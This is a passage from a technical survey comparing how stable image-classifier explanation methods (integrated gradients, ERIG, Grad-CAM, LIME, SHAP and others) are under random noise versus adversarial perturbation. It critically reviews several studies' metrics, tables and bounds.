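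High LENS scores need a baseline, though, because unrelated maps can also score highly. Two sets of 1,000 pixels scattered independently at random over a 224 by 224 image share about 2 per cent of their pixels, but about 63 per cent of the pixels in one set lie within three rows and columns of a pixel in the other. For 100 pixels on an MNIST digit and $w = 1$, the figures are about 13 and 70 per cent, so the rise from 40 to 90 per cent on MNIST is less impressive than it looks. Real top pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the chance level, so a tester would have to estimate it from the maps themselves, for instance by scoring the maps of two unrelated images against each other.

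A second version of LENS avoids the cut-off at $k$. It replaces each pixel's score with the average over the surrounding window and then computes the rank correlation. Kamath and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the $\ell_2$ distance between two maps, so existing upper limits on that distance still apply. Averaging should also help distinguish random changes from adversarial ones, because averaging over nine pixels cuts the typical change to a third if noise moves each pixel's score independently, but leaves most of the change in place if an attack raises the scores of a whole region together.

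### Whether both tests rank the explainers in the same order

A user choosing an explainer cares more about how the explainers rank than about the size of the gap between the two tests' results. Huang and colleagues found that the tests agreed on 100 MNIST digits. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did best, and gradient times input did badly, both in the worst case and in how often random perturbations caused a large change.

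Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, provide more detail on three closely related explainers. Each follows a path from a black image to the input and, at every step, divides the change in the model's output among the features. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the gradient, and IDGI, an earlier variant, in proportion to the squared gradient. The new method, ERIG, gives feature $i$ the share

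$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that feature and $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the shares. A large $\tau$ makes them nearly equal.

For the random-noise test, Myana and colleagues drew 50 uniform perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. For the attack, they used the same radius and took 100 gradient steps from each of three random starts. They searched for the perturbation that turned the explanation map furthest from its original direction without changing the predicted class. For both tests, they reported the largest change found per image.

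Measured by absolute distance, ERIG is the most stable in both tests on all six networks, followed by IDGI and then integrated gradients. On the ResNet101 network, the largest changes under noise were 0.00009 for ERIG, 0.010 for IDGI and 0.69 for integrated gradients, and under attack they were 0.00013, 0.033 and 2.04. Myana and colleagues conclude that ERIG's advantage carries over unchanged to adversarial directions.

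However, absolute distance favours any method whose scores are small. When the squared gradients are far below $\tau$, ERIG gives nearly every feature the same share. If the model's output rises by 0.9 along the path and an image has 150,528 features, equal shares are 0.000006 each and the map has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.0023, so two such maps can't be far apart.

Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a large $\tau$ makes the scores less informative, and chose $\tau = 3$ as a compromise. They also checked that ERIG still finds important pixels, by removing or revealing pixels in order of their scores and tracking the model's confidence. ERIG did about as well as the best competing methods. But this check uses only the order of the scores, which ERIG can preserve at each step even if the differences between scores are tiny.

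Relative input stability is more informative. Myana and colleagues compute it from the lengths of the whole map and the whole image rather than feature by feature. The table gives the results, where lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Network | Integrated gradients, noise | Integrated gradients, attack | IDGI, noise | IDGI, attack | ERIG, noise | ERIG, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
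| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 77.8 | 1.27 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 2.20 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 13.4 | 65.7 | 1.60 | 4.07 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 13.1 | 62.0 | 0.76 | 1.90 |

Under attack, ERIG still ranks first on all six networks, but IDGI loses its lead over integrated gradients on three of them. The two are practically tied on EVA-02. IDGI is 11 per cent worse on ViT-Base and 20 per cent worse on EfficientNet, although it was clearly better on both under noise. A user who chose IDGI based on the noise results would therefore have picked the explainer more vulnerable to attack on those two networks.

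ERIG's own increase also varies widely, from none on ResNet101 to elevenfold on EfficientNet. Dividing by the map's length corrects for small scores but not for nearly equal ones, because the component shared by all features adds to the length and barely changes.

Three values in the table are lower under attack than under noise: ERIG on ResNet101 and ViT-Base, and integrated gradients on EVA-02. This couldn't happen if the attack found the true maximum over the same set of perturbations. But the attack maximises the angle between the maps rather than the ratio in the table, so it may have missed larger ratios. It also has to keep the predicted class, which the noise test doesn't require. The attack figures are medians over images, so if the noise figures are means, a few extreme photographs could account for EVA-02's noise value of 134.2.

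Even in absolute distance, the attack moved integrated gradients only 1.8 to 3.7 times as far as the best of 50 random draws. Under the single-direction bound, 50 draws would reach less than 1 per cent of the maximum. Either many directions damage the map at this radius, or the attack fell far short of the worst case.

The attack test omits three of the six explainers in the noise test. Myana and colleagues exclude Guided IG, which chooses its path adaptively, because its output changes in jumps that a gradient attack can't follow. A search that only compares outputs, such as the genetic algorithm of Huang and colleagues, could still have tested it. They exclude Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image, because attacking it would take too much computation. This omission matters more because Blur IG came second to ERIG on the relative measure on all six networks. SmoothGrad is also missing.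 The 90-fold advantage reported for ERIG under attack is therefore over only two rivals, and it was measured by Myana and colleagues, who designed and tuned ERIG.

### Medical images under compression and under attack

The widest comparison of explainers is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, a preprint by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues. They tested ten explainers on eight networks, using children's chest X-rays and images of skin lesions and retinas. Their version of the top-k attack changes each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Instead of Gaussian noise, they used JPEG compression, reduced contrast and speckle (grainy noise from the imaging equipment), all of which occur in practice.

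Of these, only speckle is random noise in the usual sense, since compression and contrast reduction give the same result every time. But none of the three involves searching for a damaging perturbation, and they are closer to what happens to images in a clinic than independent noise on every pixel is.

Repetto and colleagues measure $\ell_2$ distance, SSIM (a standard index of visual similarity), and a new score they call agreement. To compute agreement, they average each map over 3 by 3 pixel windows, rescale it to sum to 1, and subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a distance between probability distributions) from 1. Like LENS, agreement tolerates small shifts.

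The table gives the averages for the ResNet50 network on skin lesions. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM refine this method. Higher agreement and lower distance mean a more stable explanation.

| Explainer | Agreement, attack | Agreement, JPEG | Agreement, contrast | Distance, attack | Distance, JPEG | Distance, contrast |
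|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Simple gradient | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 16.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 50.1 | 25.9 | 9.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 50.2 | 32.7 | 11.7 |
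| FinerCAM | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 54.3 | 33.9 | 13.0 |

The ranking of the eight explainers by agreement changes a great deal with the type of perturbation. Grad-CAM++ ranks first under JPEG compression and reduced contrast but ties for fifth under attack. The ranking under attack has a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking under JPEG compression and −0.60 with the ranking under reduced contrast. The explainers that best withstand reduced contrast therefore tend to be the ones that the attack damages most.

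All eight explainers rank in the same order by $\ell_2$ distance under the attack and under JPEG compression. Scores can fall further in a heat map with a broad bright area than in a map of scattered points, so much of the ordering probably reflects the style of each explainer's maps rather than its robustness. When reduced contrast replaces JPEG compression, the correlation with the attack's ordering falls to 0.31.

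The three Grad-CAM methods, which produce coarse heat maps, account for most of the disagreement. The attack lowered their agreement clearly more than JPEG compression did, while the two lowered agreement by nearly the same amount for the five other explainers. This pattern doesn't hold on every network. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, Grad-CAM++ has the highest agreement under both the attack and compression, at 0.77 each time.

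Repetto and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two other explainers on transformers. AttnLRP passes credit backwards through the attention layers, while LibraGrad corrects the gradients, which the team then fed into Grad-CAM++. AttnLRP has the higher agreement under attack in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and data set, but LibraGrad has the higher agreement in 32 of 36 comparisons under the three natural disturbances. When MedViT, a transformer for medical images, is tested on skin lesions, AttnLRP leads by 0.64 to 0.29 under attack and trails by 0.53 to 0.70 under compression. Measured by $\ell_2$ distance, however, AttnLRP is ahead in all 48 comparisons.

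The experiment is better suited to comparing how the explainers rank under each condition than to comparing the amount of damage, because the use of a search is not the only difference between the conditions. The attack covered 100 images per explainer, while the disturbances covered the full test sets. Repetto and colleagues also didn't match the size of the disturbances to the attack's budget. Only the attack preserves the predicted class. JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 0.91 to 0.77, so the predicted label changed for at least 14% of images, and it was reasonable for their explanations to change too.

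Reduced contrast is the fairest of the three comparisons because it lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The ranking by agreement also changes most in this comparison, so changed labels alone don't explain the reversal.

The agreement score also calls for caution because it stays high for any two maps that spread their importance widely. Suppose one map puts 60 per cent of its importance evenly over the left half of an image, and another puts 60 per cent evenly over the right half. Their agreement is about 0.97, although most of their importance lies on opposite sides. This effect may partly explain the simple gradient's agreement of 0.75 under attack, since its SSIM is only 0.29. Repetto and colleagues interpret the same two numbers as a sign that the map keeps its overall structure.

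### The results side by side

If a study measured how much one explainer's explanations changed, the last column shows whether random noise and adversarial search would lead to the same judgement of its stability. If the study compared explainers, the column shows whether their ranking was the same under both tests.

| Study and explanations | Distance | Random or natural change | Search | Same verdict? |
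|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ImageNet maps | Top-1000 intersection | Below 30% | Much lower | Yes, unstable under both |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ImageNet maps | Movement of the map's centre | Overall shape mostly intact | Bright area moves | No |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, influence functions | Rank correlation | 0.8 | Near 0 | No |
| Kamath and colleagues, image maps | Usual pixel-by-pixel measures | Can be as low as under attack | Low | Yes, partly because near misses count as losses |
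| Huang and colleagues, MNIST | Max-sensitivity | 15 | 36 | Partly, 2.4 times the change |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Max-sensitivity | 39 | 328 | No |
| Huang and colleagues, CelebA | Max-sensitivity | 11 | 192 | No |
| Myana and colleagues, three path methods | Absolute distance | ERIG, IDGI, integrated gradients | Same order | Yes |
| Myana and colleagues, three path methods | Relative change | ERIG, IDGI, integrated gradients | Last two swap on three of six networks | First place only |
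| Repetto and colleagues, ResNet50, skin lesions | Agreement | Grad-CAM++ first | SmoothGrad first | No |
| Repetto and colleagues, ResNet50, skin lesions | $\ell_2$ distance, JPEG | SmoothGrad first | Same order of all eight | Yes |
| Repetto and colleagues, transformers | Agreement | LibraGrad ahead in 32 of 36 | AttnLRP ahead in 11 of 12 | No |

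## How common the harmful perturbations are

An adversarial search that ruins an explanation proves that at least one harmful perturbation lies within the budget. A user who faces only ordinary noise also needs to know how common harmful perturbations are. If one perturbation in fifty is harmful, the user will encounter one often, but if only one in a billion is, the user will probably never see it, even though an attacker can still find it.

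### The probability of misinterpretation

Huang and colleagues measure this frequency. They count a perturbation as a misinterpretation if it keeps the predicted class but moves the explanation past a threshold $t$. The probability of misinterpretation is then

$$M_t(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim P}\big[\text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)\ \text{and}\ D(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)) > t\big],$$

where $P$ is uniform over the perturbations within the budget. Their threshold is a Pearson correlation below 0.4 between the old and new maps, a rule of thumb for inconsistent explanations. Because $D$ is 1 divided by the correlation, this means $t = 2.5$. The formula has an odd gap, since a nearly reversed map with a correlation of −0.9 gives $D = -1.1$ and doesn't count.

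Researchers have studied this question for longer with class labels than with explanations. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes worst-case robustness, which depends on whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label, from probabilistic robustness, which depends on what proportion of them do. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), training on random perturbations improves a classifier's probabilistic robustness but leaves its worst-case robustness near zero.

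The adversarial test and the average each give only partial information about $M_t(x)$. If the explanation changes continuously and the worst perturbation moves it by more than $t$, perturbations very close to that one do too, so $M_t(x)$ is positive, but it could be 0.5 or $10^{-40}$. The average $R(x)$ gives an upper limit, because $M_t(x) \le R(x)/t$ for any distance that is never negative. For example, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* implies a mean movement of 0.008 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, so at most 2 per cent of the noisy copies moved the explanation by more than 0.4, though the true share could be 1 per cent or one in a billion.

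The choice of threshold can also decide which explainer looks safer. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, a random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ always moves B's explanation by exactly $\epsilon$ and typically moves A's by $0.1\epsilon$. At a threshold of $0.5\epsilon$, B fails every time and A about once in 1.7 million draws. At a threshold of $2\epsilon$, B never fails, while A fails with a probability of about $10^{-90}$, so in practice A fails only under attack.

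### Estimating a probability too small to sample

The obvious way to estimate $M_t(x)$ is to draw $n$ random perturbations and count the misinterpretations. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

A few thousand draws are enough to estimate $p$ when it is $1/50$, but when $p$ is one in a billion, a million draws will almost certainly contain no misinterpretation and give an estimate of zero.

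Engineers developed subset simulation to estimate the probability of rare structural failures. It breaks the problem into steps that are each easy to sample. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied the same idea to label changes, under the name multi-level splitting, before it was used for explanations.

1. Draw a batch of random perturbations and compute how far each moves the explanation.
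2. Set a first threshold that a tenth of the batch passes, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until the batch is back to its original size, then let each copy take many small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the budget, changes the class or falls back below the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold that a tenth of the new batch passes, and repeat until the threshold reaches $t$.

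The random steps in the third stage spread the copies out, so that they resemble a random sample of all the perturbations past the current threshold. The share that passes the next threshold is therefore a conditional probability, and the product of these shares estimates $M_t(x)$:

$$M_t(x) = \Pr[F_1]\,\Pr[F_2 \mid F_1] \cdots \Pr[F_m \mid F_{m-1}],$$

where $F_i$ means passing the $i$-th threshold and $F_m$ is the misinterpretation itself.

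In one MNIST experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated that about one perturbation in 209,000 is harmful (a natural log probability of −12.25). They report that a relative error of about 14 per cent requires 15,000 samples with subset simulation and 11.3 million with plain sampling. The 15,000 samples correspond to six batches of 2,500. A tenth of each of the first five batches passed the next threshold, and about 48 per cent of the last batch passed the final one, which gives a probability of $0.1^5 \times 0.48 = 4.8 \times 10^{-6}$.

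The count of 15,000 leaves out the random steps between batches, and subset simulation has to compute a new explanation at nearly every step. With the 250 steps per copy that Huang and colleagues use in their main experiments, refilling five batches takes about 3.1 million explanations. That is about four times fewer than plain sampling needs, not 750 times fewer. The gap widens for rarer events, because the number of explanations needed grows in proportion to $1/p$ for plain sampling but only with about the square of $\ln p$ for subset simulation. For a CelebA probability of one in 45 trillion, plain sampling would need $9 \times 10^{14}$ explanations and subset simulation about 8 million, including those for the random steps.

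Even so, testing slow explainers this way takes a long time. On CelebA, 1,000 explanations take 0.06 seconds with gradient times input but more than 12 minutes with LIME, on the same graphics processor. At 250 steps per copy, refilling a 1,000-copy batch once would take about 16 seconds with gradient times input and about 51 hours with LIME.

Huang and colleagues checked subset simulation against plain sampling with 100 million draws, and the two sets of estimates nearly coincided. But at a log-probability of −18, 100 million draws contain only about 1.5 misinterpretations on average, so the check can't test values much lower than that, and many of their published values are far lower. Subset simulation could also underestimate the probability if the harmful perturbations form a small, isolated region that the copies can't reach by gradual steps.

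### The same models under both measures

Huang and colleagues applied both measures to models trained in several ways, using 100 images from each data set. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the training loss, Hessian regularisation penalises large second derivatives, and adversarial training uses images perturbed to raise the loss. The worst-case column gives the lowest correlation their genetic search found without changing the label, so higher values are better. The last column converts the log-probability into a frequency.

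| Data set | Training | Worst-case correlation | Log-probability | One perturbation in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 0.06 | −3.87 | 48 |
| MNIST | Gradient regularisation | 0.10 | −15.69 | 6.5 million |
| MNIST | Hessian regularisation | 0.17 | −21.27 | 1.7 billion |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.21 | −28.67 | 2.8 trillion |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.02 | −18.63 | 120 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient regularisation | 0.01 | −21.77 | 2.8 billion |
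| CIFAR-10 | Hessian regularisation | 0.08 | −99.20 | $10^{43}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.25 | −100 | at the floor |
| CelebA | Standard | 0.08 | −21.58 | 2.4 billion |
| CelebA | Gradient regularisation | 0.06 | −70.22 | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| CelebA | Hessian regularisation | 0.09 | −100 | at the floor |
| CelebA | Adversarial | 0.55 | −100 | at the floor |

The standard MNIST and CelebA models are about equally vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, with worst-case correlations of 0.06 and 0.08. But harmful perturbations are far more common on MNIST, where about one in 50 random perturbations ruins the explanation, compared with about four in 10 billion on CelebA.

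The two measures differ most clearly for gradient regularisation on CelebA. It makes misinterpretations about $10^{21}$ times rarer, but the worst-case correlation falls from 0.08 to 0.06. The search itself could easily cause a difference of 0.02, so the safe conclusion is that the worst case didn't improve. On MNIST, however, the training methods rank in the same order on both measures.

Each measure also distinguishes poorly at one end of its range. Correlation flattens out near zero, and the probability has a lower limit because Huang and colleagues stop the algorithm at a log-probability of −100, or about four in $10^{44}$. Hessian regularisation and adversarial training both reach that limit on CelebA, although their worst-case correlations are 0.09 and 0.55.

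Random perturbations can also change labels and explanations at very different rates. The standard MNIST model's label changes for about one perturbation in 35 billion, far less often than its explanation fails. On CelebA, the label changes more often, about once in a million perturbations, while the explanation fails once in 2.4 billion.

Huang and colleagues average the logarithms of these frequencies over the images, which gives a geometric mean that a few extremely small probabilities can greatly reduce. If one image has a probability of 0.1 and another $10^{-30}$, the geometric mean is about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, although a user who picks one of the two images at random faces a risk of 5 per cent. In the extreme, the CelebA average of −21.58 could come from 78 photographs whose explanations fail under nearly every perturbation and 22 whose probabilities are at or near the floor. The share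 of images above a stated risk would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the explanations.

It also isn't clear how much noise the MNIST frequency of one in 50 refers to, because Huang and colleagues give the radius as 0.3 in their text and 0.1 in an appendix.

### The same explainers under both measures

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients led on both measures on MNIST. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of a baseline input, which avoids relying on the gradient at a single point where the model may curve sharply. In a separate experiment, integrated gradients also led on both measures for all four CIFAR-10 networks. The other three explainers ranked differently on the two measures for three of these networks. On MobileNetV2 their order reversed completely, so that DeepLIFT did best of the three in the worst case but had the most frequent misinterpretations.

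A test on 20 ImageNet photographs with a Wide ResNet-50-2, a large image classifier, adds two explainers. Extremal Perturbations searches for the image region that most increases the model's output, and FullGrad combines gradient maps from every layer.

| Explainer | Worst-case correlation | Log-probability | One perturbation in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.13 | −4.3 | 75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.16 | −4.6 | 99 |
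| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | −39.2 | $10^{17}$ |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | −98.7 | $7 \times 10^{42}$ |
| FullGrad | 0.32 | −100 | at the floor |

Both measures rank the five explainers in the same order. In the worst case, all five average below the 0.4 limit, so none is safe against an attacker. But under random perturbations of this size, the last three are stable, judging by these averages, and the first two fail in about one draw in a hundred.

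LIME and SHAP did much worse on MNIST, where 63 to 73 per cent of random perturbations caused a misinterpretation. One cause is that both explainers first divide the image into about 40 segments, and the noise changes the segment borders. When Huang and colleagues kept the segments fixed for LIME, the probability of a misinterpretation on MNIST fell from 69 per cent to about one in $7 \times 10^{14}$, and the worst-case correlation rose from nearly zero to 0.36. On CIFAR-10, fixing the segments lowered the probability from one in 44 to the floor but left the worst-case correlation at 0.0004, so it removed the accidental failures but gave no protection against an attacker.

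### Revealing more of the input

Frequency measures can also test whether an explanation contains enough information to support the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) changes which features the model receives and checks whether its prediction stays the same. It doesn't add noise to the input or compute a second explanation, so its results don't directly measure how far an attribution moves when the input changes.

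For images, the test starts by dividing the picture into 196 patches. The explainer selects the top quarter, which is 49 patches, and the model classifies the picture with all the others masked. The tester then reveals up to $r$ more patches. The explanation is *hard stable* at radius $r$ if the model predicts the same class for every possible addition. Soft stability instead uses the share of additions that preserve the prediction:

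$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\text{class}(x \odot \alpha') = \text{class}(x \odot \alpha)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each masked one, $x \odot \alpha$ is the masked image, and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every mask that reveals at most $r$ more patches, all equally likely. Hard stability requires $\tau_r = 1$. In one example, a vision transformer predicts a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to a coral reef. That explanation isn't hard stable at radius 3, even if nearly all other additions of three patches leave the prediction unchanged.

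Checking hard stability exactly soon becomes impossible. With 147 hidden patches there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three, and about $10^{15}$ ways to reveal up to ten. An estimate of $\tau_r$ needs far fewer. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its true value, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\tau_r$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if the number of draws satisfies

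$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.1$ this gives 150 draws, regardless of the model or the number of patches.

If every draw preserves the prediction, fewer draws are enough to conclude that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of additions would change it, namely $N \ge \ln \eta / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or 22 draws for the same settings. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but hard stability allows no exceptions and this result allows up to 10 per cent. They acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes applications. Simple sampling is suited only to common failures, because bringing $\varepsilon$ down to one in a million requires 1.5 trillion draws under the first formula and 2.3 million under the second.

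An earlier method, multiplicative smoothing, can prove hard stability, but only for a model that averages its predictions over many random masks. If each mask keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$, the proof covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added features. At $\lambda = 0.25$, that is two patches out of 147.

Jin and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, a gradient-based method called MFABA and a random selection of features on 2,000 ImageNet images. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four explainers beat the random selection. On 10,653 tweets, the differences between explainers were less clear. For images, the stability rate at radius 100 is nearly the same as at radius 90, because most of the masks that reveal up to 100 of the 147 patches reveal about 73.

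LIME and SHAP performed best here but did badly in the MNIST experiment of Huang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a selection of patches can be sufficient for the prediction even if the explainer would select different patches after a small change to the image.

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) fix a quality that an explanation must meet, such as how well it fits the model's outputs, and look for the largest $\ell_\infty$ region around the input where the same explanation meets it with high probability. A user can then reuse the explanation within that region instead of computing a new one.

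### Pairs of real inputs

A frequency can also come from natural variation between data points, without any invented noise. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, draw pairs of inputs from the data distribution and keep those at most $r$ apart. An explainer's *astuteness* is the share of these pairs whose explanations differ by no more than $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

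$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr_{x,x'}\big[\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le \lambda\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\| \le r\big].$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio, while astuteness is how often the ratio stays below a chosen limit. A model is *probabilistically Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if, for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the pairs, its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

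Khan and colleagues connect the two. They state that explainers that remove one feature at a time have astuteness of at least $1-\alpha$ when $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$, with distances in the $\ell_2$ norm. SHAP has the same $\lambda$, but its guarantee can be weaker because it depends on how the model behaves on masked inputs. For RISE, which averages predictions over random masks, they prove a result only if the model meets its Lipschitz condition for every pair of inputs.

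The proof of the one-feature result also assumes that masking a feature doesn't enlarge the difference between two predictions, and the result can fail without this assumption. Suppose a model outputs 0 for all real inputs, but when feature 1 is masked, it outputs 1 if feature 2 exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The model is smooth on real data, yet the score of feature 1 jumps from 0 to −1 as feature 2 crosses 1.5.

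In the experiments, measured astuteness always exceeded the predicted minimum, often by a wide margin. For SHAP with a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, measured astuteness averaged 0.994 over a range of $\lambda$, while the predicted minimum averaged 0.661. Networks trained to be smoother gave more astute explanations at the same $\lambda$.

The radius makes these results hard to interpret as local stability. Khan and colleagues set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs count as neighbours. On MNIST, only about a tenth of all pairs show the same digit, so at least 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs show different digits. The explanations for those pairs ought to differ, but the definition includes them because it doesn't require the predictions to match.

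Khan and colleagues also compared the astuteness of LIME and SHAP on four tabular data sets and two models, and set the results beside published values of relative input stability. The same explainer did better on both measures in five of the eight comparisons. LIME was more astute on all four data sets for a neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of them for logistic regression.

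## What smoothing, training and certificates change under each test

SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of an input with random noise added, which can also limit how much an adversarial perturbation changes the explanation. The attacker can shift the input but cannot control the noise. If the shift is small, the noisy copies of the original and shifted inputs come from largely overlapping distributions, so their average gradients tend to be similar.

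### Averaging over shared copies

Smoothing averages the explanations of many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every feature. The copies of an input $x$ and of a perturbed input $x + \delta$ follow distributions that differ only along the direction of $\delta$, so their overlap depends on $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and not on the number of features. The overlap contributes equally to both averages. If the explanation of a single copy never has a length above $M$, the averages can therefore differ by at most $2M$ times the fraction of either distribution outside the overlap.

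| Length of the perturbation | Shared copies | Largest change in the smoothed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 96% | $0.08M$ |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 80% | $0.39M$ |
| $1\sigma$ | 62% | $0.77M$ |
| $2\sigma$ | 32% | $1.37M$ |
| $4\sigma$ | 5% | $1.91M$ |

Without smoothing, a perturbation of any length, however short, could change the explanation by up to $2M$.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) presents this result as a Lipschitz bound. It states that if the model's gradient is never longer than $M$, SmoothGrad changes by at most $M/(2\sigma)$ times the length of the perturbation. This constant is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, the gradient is $-1$ or $+1$, so $M = 1$ and the claimed limit is $0.5/\sigma$, but the smoothed gradient rises at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. The error arises because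 the proof mixes two definitions of the distance between distributions that differ by a factor of two. Using one definition gives $M/\sigma$, and the overlap calculation above gives $0.80M/\sigma$. Neither corrected bound depends on the number of features.

The same bound covers C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws Gaussian copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs with equal weights, and reports its coefficients. With unlimited samples, the coefficient of feature $i$ is the covariance between that feature and the model's output, divided by $\sigma^2$. By Stein's lemma, this equals the average of the $i$-th partial derivative over the copies, which is SmoothGrad's score. The proof doesn't extend to the usual LIME for images, which masks segments of the picture.

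The overlap between the noise clouds around the original and perturbed inputs is independent of the number of features only for $\ell_2$ budgets. The image attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues change each of 150,528 numbers by up to 8 brightness levels, so the perturbation can have an $\ell_2$ length of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, that is 61 standard deviations, and the two clouds barely overlap.

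### When averaging lowers the worst case

Yeh and colleagues prove a related theorem that needs no limit on the gradient. If $\bar\phi$ is the average of an explanation $\phi$ over noise $\eta$, then

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\bar\phi, x, r) \le \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x+\eta, r).$$

Smoothing gives an explanation whose max-sensitivity is at most the average of the unsmoothed explanation's max-sensitivity at the noisy copies. Suppose 5 per cent of the copies lie near a kink and have a max-sensitivity of 1, while the rest have 0.02. The smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is then at most 0.069. An input near the kink becomes much more stable, but an input that started at 0.02 may become less stable.

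Smoothing does not reduce curvature that is the same everywhere. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = 5x_1^2$ is $10x_1$, and its average over symmetric noise is still $10x_1$. For a twice-differentiable model, SmoothGrad's change matrix is the average of the Hessians at the noisy copies of the input, so smoothing helps only as far as these Hessians differ and partly cancel.

For example, suppose the Hessian of each copy has only one non-zero singular value, equal to 10. Its direction is the same in half of the copies and perpendicular to that in the other half. The averaged Hessian then has two singular values of 5. The largest singular value, which determines the adversarial result, falls by 50 per cent, from 10 to 5. The Frobenius norm, which determines the random result, falls by 29 per cent, from 10 to 7.1. For the averaged Hessian, neither quantity can exceed its average over the copies,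 so smoothing tends to improve the results of both tests, though not equally.

### The cost of averaging

A smoothed map describes a neighbourhood of the input instead of a single point, and that neighbourhood is much larger than the perturbations the map protects against. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ has a Euclidean norm of about 78, but the bound is only useful for perturbations with a norm up to roughly $\sigma$, or 0.2.

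Yeh and colleagues give an example where averaging the gradient over a wide area helps. Their function of two features has the value 16 at the point (20, 11.9), where its gradient is (1, 0), so the second feature seems irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) the gradient is (0, 1). Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5). Raising the second feature from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the function to 18, as the averaged gradient predicts, whereas the gradient at the point predicts no change. But a rise of only 0.05 leaves the function unchanged, as the gradient at the point predicts, while the averaged gradient wrongly predicts an increase.

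*Infidelity* measures an explanation's accuracy as the mean squared difference between the change in output it predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. On MNIST, SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of the simple gradient from 4.12 to 1.84, and that of integrated gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. The MNIST perturbation replaces the digit with a noisy blank image, so the test favours explanations that describe a wide neighbourhood of the input. On ImageNet, where the perturbation removes square patches, SmoothGrad lowered the simple gradient's infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

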